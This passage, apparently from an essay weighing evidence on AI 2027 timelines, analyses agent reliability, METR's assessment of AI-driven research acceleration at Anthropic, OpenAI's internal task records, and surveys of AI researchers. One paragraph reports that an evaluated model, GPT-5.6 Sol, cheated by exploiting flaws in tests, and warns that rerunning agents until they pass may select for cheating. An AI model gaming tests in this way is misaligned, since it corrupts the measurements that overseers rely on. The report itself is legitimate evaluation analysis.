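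This is a real improvement, but it can't be converted into a time horizon or a doubling time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Results from actual jobs also look weaker than the headline figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google that were far below those implied by benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee set by the research group Epoch AI.

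### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, argued on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that dependable agents would take about a decade. When Patel asked what would take so long, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work," as quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025).

Karpathy thought agents still lacked several abilities, including continual learning and competent use of a computer. He also drew on his years at Tesla, where an impressive demonstration came long before a dependable product. He argued that each "nine" of reliability takes roughly the same amount of work, whether it is the first (90%), the second (99%) or the third (99.9%). He recalled that Tesla had gained only two or three nines in about five years, and he expected software to be similar wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

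Ord's model has the same structure. On tasks of a fixed length, each extra nine of reliability requires a failure rate about ten times lower, which takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. Each nine therefore takes nearly two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, much like Karpathy's experience at Tesla, and one year if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The dispute is largely about speed and how many nines of reliability the job needs. Starting from a time horizon of 27 hours at 50% reliability, an agent that completes an eight-hour task 99% of the time is about 16 months away at the November 2026 pace, if the failure rate is constant. With Ord's revised curve, it is about two and a half years away. It would take a full decade only if progress slowed a lot or the job needed many more nines. Karpathy could reply that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, and that agents might need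 the abilities he listed before they could be dependable outside a test. The judgment tasks, unlike METR's programming results, give that reply some support.

The day after the interview appeared, Karpathy wrote that his timelines were five to ten times as long as those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of people who dismiss AI.

FutureSearch had expected practical obstacles to make the superhuman coder take about three times as long as AI 2027's other forecasters thought. One obstacle was that the scenario needs at least one leading company to spend most of its resources on AI for its own research. FutureSearch doubted that many would, because selling products to consumers pays better. It said Karpathy's argument was better than its own for readers who know AI well.

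FutureSearch then compared that expectation with six months of evidence. Anthropic was focusing heavily on coding agents and using them internally. OpenAI had moved toward consumer products with a video app and shopping features, although it had also built a coding agent. Google DeepMind had not changed much, while xAI and Meta were working on AI companions. FutureSearch also thought that Anthropic, the company most committed to faster research, was the most likely to slow down for safety. It took all this as "(light) evidence" for its later date.

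Light is about right. A company can sell shopping tools and automate its research at the same time, and a coding agent built for customers is useful to the company's own engineers. By November 2026 OpenAI and Google were both publishing data on how well AI did their employees' work, so interest in automating research had clearly spread beyond Anthropic. The response also barely addresses reliability, which was Karpathy's main point. Dan Schwarz, who wrote it, said his personal view was closer to the San Francisco party than to Karpathy or to FutureSearch's median forecast.

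### How reliable an automated researcher has to be

A research company can delete bad code and try again, so the 99% horizon is the wrong standard for much of AI research.

A person can check an agent's one attempt at a task and do the task by hand if the attempt fails. If checking takes a fraction c of the time needed to do the task by hand, and the agent succeeds with probability p, the person spends an expected c + (1 − p) of that time. This saves time whenever p is greater than c. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, an agent that succeeds on 11% of attempts saves a little time. If understanding the agent's code takes 60% as long, the agent has to succeed on more than 60% of attempts. When a computer does the checking, c is close to zero, so almost any success rate saves time.

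Repeated attempts help less than they seem to, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. If five attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But according to METR, on tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table assumes that it succeeds half the time on the mixed third.

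| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if attempts are independent | Chance with GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

After a few attempts, the tasks a model still fails need a different model or a person. Zhao cites a similar pattern across all of METR's data. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

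Breaking a long job into parts can raise reliability much more. If an agent completes a 27-hour task half the time, and the task divides into nine three-hour parts, then at a constant failure rate the agent completes each part about 93% of the time. If a test catches every failure and the agent gets up to three independent tries at each part, it completes the whole job 99.6% of the time and uses only about 8% more computing power than a single attempt at the whole job. But METR deliberately chooses tasks that don't divide easily. Its example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

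The results of rerunning an agent until it passes a test also depend on how accurate the test is. Suppose a test passes all correct work and one in ten wrong answers. If the agent succeeds half the time, 91% of the work that passes is correct, but if it succeeds 10% of the time, only 53% is. A less reliable agent therefore needs a stricter test, and agents can learn to exploit the test. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. Rerunning such an agent until it passes may select for attempts that cheat.

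AI 2027's timelines supplement used 80% horizons for its superhuman coder, which is a sensible compromise for coding but doesn't suit every part of AI research. An agent looking for a faster way to train a small model can fail 99 times out of 100, as long as each trial takes little compute and the speedup is measured correctly. An agent that launches a training run on most of a company's chips needs to be far more reliable, because a subtle error could waste weeks of computing time. Designing an evaluation is even harder to automate by trial and error, since METR's researchers had to judge for themselves that the models' designs weren't useful, and no automatic test could have shown an agent that it needed to try again.

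## Records of AI at work inside companies

AI 2027's forecast depends on AI speeding up research at a leading company, which benchmarks measure only indirectly. Companies' own records measure it more directly. They cover how much code researchers produce, how often AI finishes the tasks they give it, and how fast each new model improves on the last, but they are harder to interpret than a test with known answers. The first careful trial of AI's effect on experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down.

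### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on tasks from their own projects, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. If the developers had chosen, they would have used AI where they expected it to help, and METR could not have separated the effect of AI from differences between the tasks. METR (2025) found that the developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

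METR called its developer study a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. That setting was probably hard for AI, because people who know a project thoroughly need less help with it. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked matters more for judging later evidence, since much of that evidence consists of people's impressions.

By November, METR (2025) had around 40 developers and about 300 tasks in a larger trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that newer models seem to speed developers up, but that its method was no longer reliable because developers had become so reluctant to work without AI. If developers leave out the tasks on which they would most miss AI, the trial measures its effect only on the tasks where it helps least.

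### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this means for research, in an analysis with which some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa (2026) started from a standard formula in economics:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa put at about half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result stays close to 2.8 whether or not extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, researchers will shift their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that AI had sped up coding enormously, freeing a lot of time for other work.

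Lines of code are a poor measure of output, though. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's line count is inflated to the same degree, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and researchers' output has roughly doubled. Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive.

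The company's progress would speed up by less than its researchers' work, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cited a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research grows in proportion to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. Under that rule, making researchers 2.8 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the pace of research requires making them 3.5 times as fast. In April Anthropic had said that AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a doubling, but by November METR had a different view.

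### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither tried those models nor asked to.

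METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Most of the team shared this view. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
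|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise METR |

The public evidence alone would support a much weaker conclusion. The lowest of the alternative analyses show hardly any acceleration, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than others did, or its earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later improvement look too large.

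Unreleased models strengthen the case somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the increase means that AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used that figure when they moved their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

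The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor. Another recalled that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas.

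Almost all of this is AI helping people, which is still some way from the scenario's automated researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff saw signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing for another year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this.

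### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimated this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Better algorithms need both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers get faster, they have to work about four to nine times as fast, the square of two to three. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

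Staff voting by emoji in informal Slack polls reported that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra thought the match was surprisingly good. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right because developers in an earlier trial were wrong even about whether AI helped.

Tadepalli (2026) had defended similar numbers in an earlier essay, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* he found them implausible. He calculated that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. He doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree. The 98% fits a common assumption that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, because colleagues duplicate work and wait for one another. Matching a sevenfold speedup then takes 7² = 49 times as many people, so a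 company with the AI could keep one researcher in 49 and produce as much as its full team did without it.

OpenAI had asked its own researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, this implies a speedup of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3. Tadepalli estimated that this speedup would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10–12%, though he expected the true effect to be somewhat larger.

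The survey leaves out part of AI's effect because it compares new models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. Still, people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how many times faster they feel, and their answers to the two questions differ by almost a factor of ten.

Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic had given its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out training runs as the cause, but not experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast without help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips, so Tadepalli expected the chips to matter about as much as the AI.

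That makes it hard to divide the credit between AI and chips. If AI lets a researcher set up five experiments a day instead of one, and the company buys the chips to run them, neither would have achieved much without the other. AI 2027's forecast depends on the chips, whatever the exact split. If progress relies on a fast-growing supply of them, it will slow when that growth slows, however good the AI becomes.

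### OpenAI's record of completed tasks

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor. Very little of the agents' work was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities.

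The follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model for its users).

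The average therefore depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If there were only these two types and 39% of the tasks were monitoring, agents would succeed at 46% overall. If monitoring grew to 60% of the tasks, the average would rise to 57% without any agent improving. Monitoring did grow as a use of agents between January and August. But in the two-type example, that growth can't account for the whole increase since March, because agents would have succeeded at 25% even with no monitoring tasks, above the 23% that OpenAI recorded.

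As researchers come to trust agents, they may give them harder or vaguer tasks of the same length. The success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

The scoring has weaknesses too. For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the open-ended ones. It also counted successes that needed human help, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

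### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

The writer Ramez Naam argues that records like these contradict both AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's time horizons. He calculates that the task lengths AI 2027 implies at an 80% success rate are 111 times those at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. He also estimates that the best models of September 1, 2026 have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on benchmarks, which is 133 times the figure for OpenAI and 177 times that for Google.

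These ratios imply very short horizons at work. Dividing 26.7 hours (1,602 minutes) by 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives about nine minutes for Google.

The table compares the 12 minutes at OpenAI with three benchmark figures. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR did not measure it, and it looks too high. METR's longest horizon for a public model, 27 hours, is for a success rate of only 50%.

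| Estimate of the 80% horizon on benchmarks | Length | Multiple of 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's reconstruction | 26.7 hours | 133 |
| METR's 27 hours, converted with a constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | About 43 |
| METR's 27 hours, converted with Ord's falling failure rate | 4.1 hours | About 20 |

Naam's own ratios also drop, to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, when he compares each company's record with the benchmark estimate for the matching model. So the gap is still very large, but it is probably a factor of 20 to 40 rather than 133.

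The gap is also partly a result of measuring the horizon at an 80% success rate. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours, their 50% horizon is around two and a half hours, and METR's 27 hours is only 11 times as long. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would then be about 52 minutes. An 80% horizon of only 12 minutes would mean that agents fail surprisingly often on very short tasks.

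Such failures may have little to do with task length. A researcher may make a vague request, rely on a conversation the agent never saw, or ask for something impossible. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its tests, but workplace records include whatever people ask for.

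The same job can also count as longer in METR's tests than in OpenAI's records, because METR mostly times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI estimates times for work its own researchers know well.

The quantities are therefore not directly comparable, and AI 2027 allows for this by adding time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Naam's ratios are more useful as a test of whether it adds enough. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 11 is about a year of progress, a factor of 33 is a year and a half, and a factor of 133 is just over two years. Lifland and Jurkovic expected each gap to take only a few months, so even the smallest ratio suggests that real work is harder than they thought, unless that ratio combines several gaps.

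This conversion assumes that agents improve as fast at work as on benchmarks. Naam argues that they don't, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If he is right, the delay will keep growing.

The success rates that OpenAI published don't show how fast the horizon is growing. If agents are equally likely to fail at every point in a task, an increase from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon doubles every seven or eight months, half as fast as on METR's tasks. But if agents also fail often on very short tasks, as the 12-minute figure implies, success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. The same increase then reflects a much larger gain in the length of tasks agents can handle, and the horizon doubles about every three and a half months, as fast as on METR's tasks. Several more quarters of data, with success rates for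 each length of task, would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

In an addendum to his essay, Naam answered three objections from critics: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that some of the recorded tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The last objection could matter a lot, because the AI 2027 scenario requires only one company to automate its research. Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so the objection is hard to test, and Naam called the company's secrecy irresponsible.

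### Evidence that the companies choose

A company that publishes such records also decides what to count and how to describe it. In May, before the November assessment, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that used a staff survey to argue that the company's models posed little risk of automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR thought the survey provided little evidence even without this error, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

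In an August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which Brinsa describes, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

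For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key measures of progress and details of forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help competitors move faster, which is plausible because any rival would value a list of what speeds up research most. Anthropic also dropped, before METR had reached a conclusion, a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

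METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could reveal where a redaction mattered. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and had declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This makes the assessment more trustworthy than a company's own announcement, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment for the doubled pace and AI's share of it.

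AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. Fast progress impresses investors, and Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock offering that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But crossing a safety threshold also gives others a reason to demand a slowdown, so an outsider can't assume that the published figures are too high.

Some of the records are fairly robust to these problems. Spending of $2,400 a day on agents for the median researcher is hard to explain unless OpenAI finds them useful. It is much harder to tell how much progress the spending produces. A company could make that clearer by having outsiders score the agents' attempts at a random sample of all the tasks its researchers do, including those they never give to AI. Repeating this each quarter with the same rules would show a trend that didn't depend on what researchers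 chose to delegate.

### From AI research to every other field

Tadepalli's broadest objection would apply even if METR's estimate were exactly right. The assessment covers how fast AI is improving and how much it helps AI research. It contains no evidence on whether an AI that masters AI research will soon match top experts in law, medicine or management. People who expect AGI to arrive late often accept that AI research will speed up, but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that AI companies don't have.

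In Lifland and colleagues' model, as Tadepalli describes it, getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI is just another stage of AI research, so anything that speeds up the research brings both milestones closer. This is how an assessment of one company's research could lead them to forecast a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The assumption is reasonable if better algorithms can make up for missing data. Human experts show that this is possible in principle, since a doctor learns from thousands of patients, not millions. Automated researchers might find a way for models to learn as efficiently, and many copies could then pool what they learned. The assumption is weaker for work such as reorganizing a department, where results take months to arrive, as they do in tests of continual learning.

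Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in such fuzzy tasks plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. OpenAI's records offer a small reason to take it seriously, since agents' success rates differed by a factor of three between monitoring a training run and writing inference code, both technical work at the same company.

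## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers point to later dates than AI 2027 does. Skeptics often cite one in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Most AI researchers don't work at the few companies that train the largest models, so they have only an outside view of the acceleration recorded there.

### The 76% who doubted scaling

That figure comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025, a month before AI 2027 (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report, which covers 17 topics. AAAI also surveyed its community on those topics and got 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North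 America.

In its chapter on AGI, the panel wrote that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported this as 76% of 475 people, or 361. That number is probably far too high, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on perceptions of AI, and 31% those on AI with a physical body. In the chapters on agents and ethics, most of the percentages fit totals of 167 and 160 respondents, about a third of the sample. If between 31% and 55% of the sample answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

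Even with the lower number of answers, 147, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, too small for the majority to be a fluke. Selection bias is a bigger problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who chaired the chapter on perceptions, warned that people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't (Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*). The direction of any bias is hard to guess, since questions about AGI could attract both people working toward it and people tired of hearing about it.

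Some reports also misstated what the question was about. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the 76% as doubting that scaling large language models would achieve AGI. The survey asked about scaling up "current AI approaches", which includes every method in use at the time, so respondents were more pessimistic than that headline suggests. But the question did not cover adding new approaches.

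According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought existing systems were bad at long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and lacked a human-like memory for events. AI 2027 already assumes new methods for learning and memory, which makes the survey result much less of a problem for it. The question also didn't mention a date, so someone who expected a new method in 2026 and AGI in 2027 could honestly have answered "very unlikely".

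Other answers in the survey conflict with the scenario more directly. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Marcus holds a similar view, which, if correct, would require a much larger change of direction than AI 2027 assumes. Around 60% of those who answered the questions on factuality and trustworthiness disagreed that either problem would be solved soon. Language models have since proved open conjectures in mathematics, so the estimate about symbolic techniques now looks too high for that field, unless one counts the ordinary software around a model as symbolic, as Marcus does.

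The survey also found that 79% of those who answered disagreed that perceptions of AI's abilities matched reality. Respondents were not asked whether perceptions were too high or too low, but most probably meant too high, because 74% thought hype was driving the direction of research. Henry Kautz, who chaired the panel's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including most AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. If Kautz is right, many respondents were judging outdated models.

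### Dates from researchers at leading conferences

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, asking when they expected AI to reach various milestones. The 2022 survey drew 738 responses from authors at two conferences. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people contacted. Because that response rate is low, the results may overrepresent researchers who like thinking about the future of AI.

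AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 2023 medians and how far they had moved since 2022.

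| Survey | Responses | Median for every task (HLMI) | Median for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The change of sample doesn't explain this, because researchers from the four added venues had similar opinions to the rest. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, so respondents may have reacted to good evidence. But if one year's news can move the median by 13 years, the earlier estimate was not very firm.

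The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so as a group they considered the scenario's schedule unlikely but possible. If the probability rises steadily from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it reaches 18% in 2031, the year by which Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance. Only part of this disagreement comes from the definitions. HLMI has to beat human workers at every task, including plumbing and surgery, while AI 2027 uses "AGI" to cover only cognitive tasks.

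### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation is strange, because full automation should come no later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that full automation takes longer because companies must deploy the technology as well as develop it. But AI Impacts' definition requires only that machines able to replace workers *could* be built, so slow adoption, regulation and customers who prefer a human shouldn't affect respondents' answers.

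AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some participants and the full-automation question to others, so no individual had to notice that the two sets of dates conflicted. Participants who got the full-automation question also gave much later dates in earlier rounds, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked what the respondents thought the years after HLMI would look like (Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*). Their combined answers imply that AI would do everything better than people, including AI research, for about two generations before it could take over every job. He noted that this confused the AI Impacts team too.

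The medians may differ because the questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest a long list of small problems that each look solvable, while "every occupation" may suggest a particular nurse or judge and all the parts of their work that nobody writes down. If so, respondents were probably working out an opinion as they filled in the form, and neither median reflects a settled belief about when machines will surpass people.

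AI Impacts also varies the wording by giving a year and asking for a probability in some questions, and giving a probability and asking for a year in others. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance by 2047 should give matching answers to both, but a person who has never thought about how the probability changes over time may not.

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, giving the two milestones equal weight. The combined forecast was a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommended reporting both points rather than a single median year. The headline result for HLMI alone was a 50% chance by 2047, so a journalist could use the same survey to report either a 50% or a 20% chance by almost the same year.

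His analysis also shows that the researchers disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance of 1% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more, so the median does not reflect a shared, cautious view.

The researchers' median for HLMI in 2023 was 2047, 16 years later than Lifland's 2025 median of 2031 for AGI. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the researchers' median by more than four times as much. A survey with that much error can show that most researchers didn't expect AGI by 2027, but it is little help in deciding whether 2031 or 2047 is the better estimate.

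### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024, four months before AI 2027 came out, and heard from over 1,000 researchers. Todd reports that the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, which turned out to be 28 years too late.

That date also fits badly with the previous survey, from 2023, in which the median researcher expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, including mathematics. The two answers don't contradict each other, because an AI could be better than any mathematician and still need several years to solve a problem that none of them had solved. But it is odd to expect the most general milestone before a specific achievement in a field that suits computers so well. As with the occupations question, researchers seem to give a later date for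 a concrete example of something difficult than for an abstract description that includes it.

### Academics and company staff

Both organizations reached mainly people who publish research, and AAAI's respondents were mostly academics. Researchers at leading AI companies may think differently. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at universities such as Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth.

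Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how common a view is, but they suggest that survey results depend on who is sampled. If AAAI had surveyed mostly company researchers, it might have found far fewer than 76% who doubted scaling.

By July 2026, many employees of leading AI companies had said publicly that AI research might soon be automated. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 of these employees, says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, who wrote that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

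Unlike a survey, the petition did not count employees who disagreed. Someone could also sign it while giving rapid automation only a 10% chance, since that would be reason enough to prepare.

It is also unclear which group to trust. Company staff use models months before anyone else and can see how much of their own work the models do. But they also tend to own shares whose value depends on fast progress, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job building it. Academics have less of a financial stake, but some have spent their careers on methods that large language models have displaced, which may give them a reason to hope that scaling will fail. Since each group has a bias, a survey would be more useful if it reported their answers separately instead of averaging them.

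Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in the most recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that concern has spread well beyond a small group of campaigners. The result doesn't show when respondents expect AGI, because a researcher might want to slow down because of risks that are 20 years away or harms that AI is already causing.

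### Researchers as forecasters

AI researchers have practical experience that outside forecasters lack. Someone who has spent three years trying to make a network learn continuously, for example, has a good idea of how many promising methods fail. AI 2027 depends on several such methods working within months of each other, and most researchers with that experience expected progress to take much longer. Although the surveys never asked about the scenario, those expectations are a serious reason to doubt its timeline.

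But forecasting requires other skills. Most researchers work on one narrow problem and have no particular reason to follow how fast computing power is growing or how well AI does on tasks outside their specialty. Knowing the weaknesses of today's method can also make it harder to imagine the next one. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, two years later than the median superforecaster did.

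The AI Impacts milestones also come after the one AI 2027 most depends on. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and by their definition it need not be able to repair a roof or run a hospital. A researcher could accept their date and still give 2047 for HLMI if they expect other kinds of work to take much longer to automate.

A survey asking researchers when they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher could show whether they accept that date. Academics and company staff could be surveyed separately, with half of each group asked about the tasks involved in AI research and half about the job as a whole. If the two versions again produced dates decades apart, the answers would be of little use for judging the scenario.

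## Panels of superforecasters and experts

Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have forecasting records that anyone can check. Several projects have asked them about AI, usually alongside experts, and most of their dates are much later than AI 2027's. There is also disagreement within the AI 2027 project itself, but it is small enough to trace to particular assumptions.

### Three forecasts from inside the project

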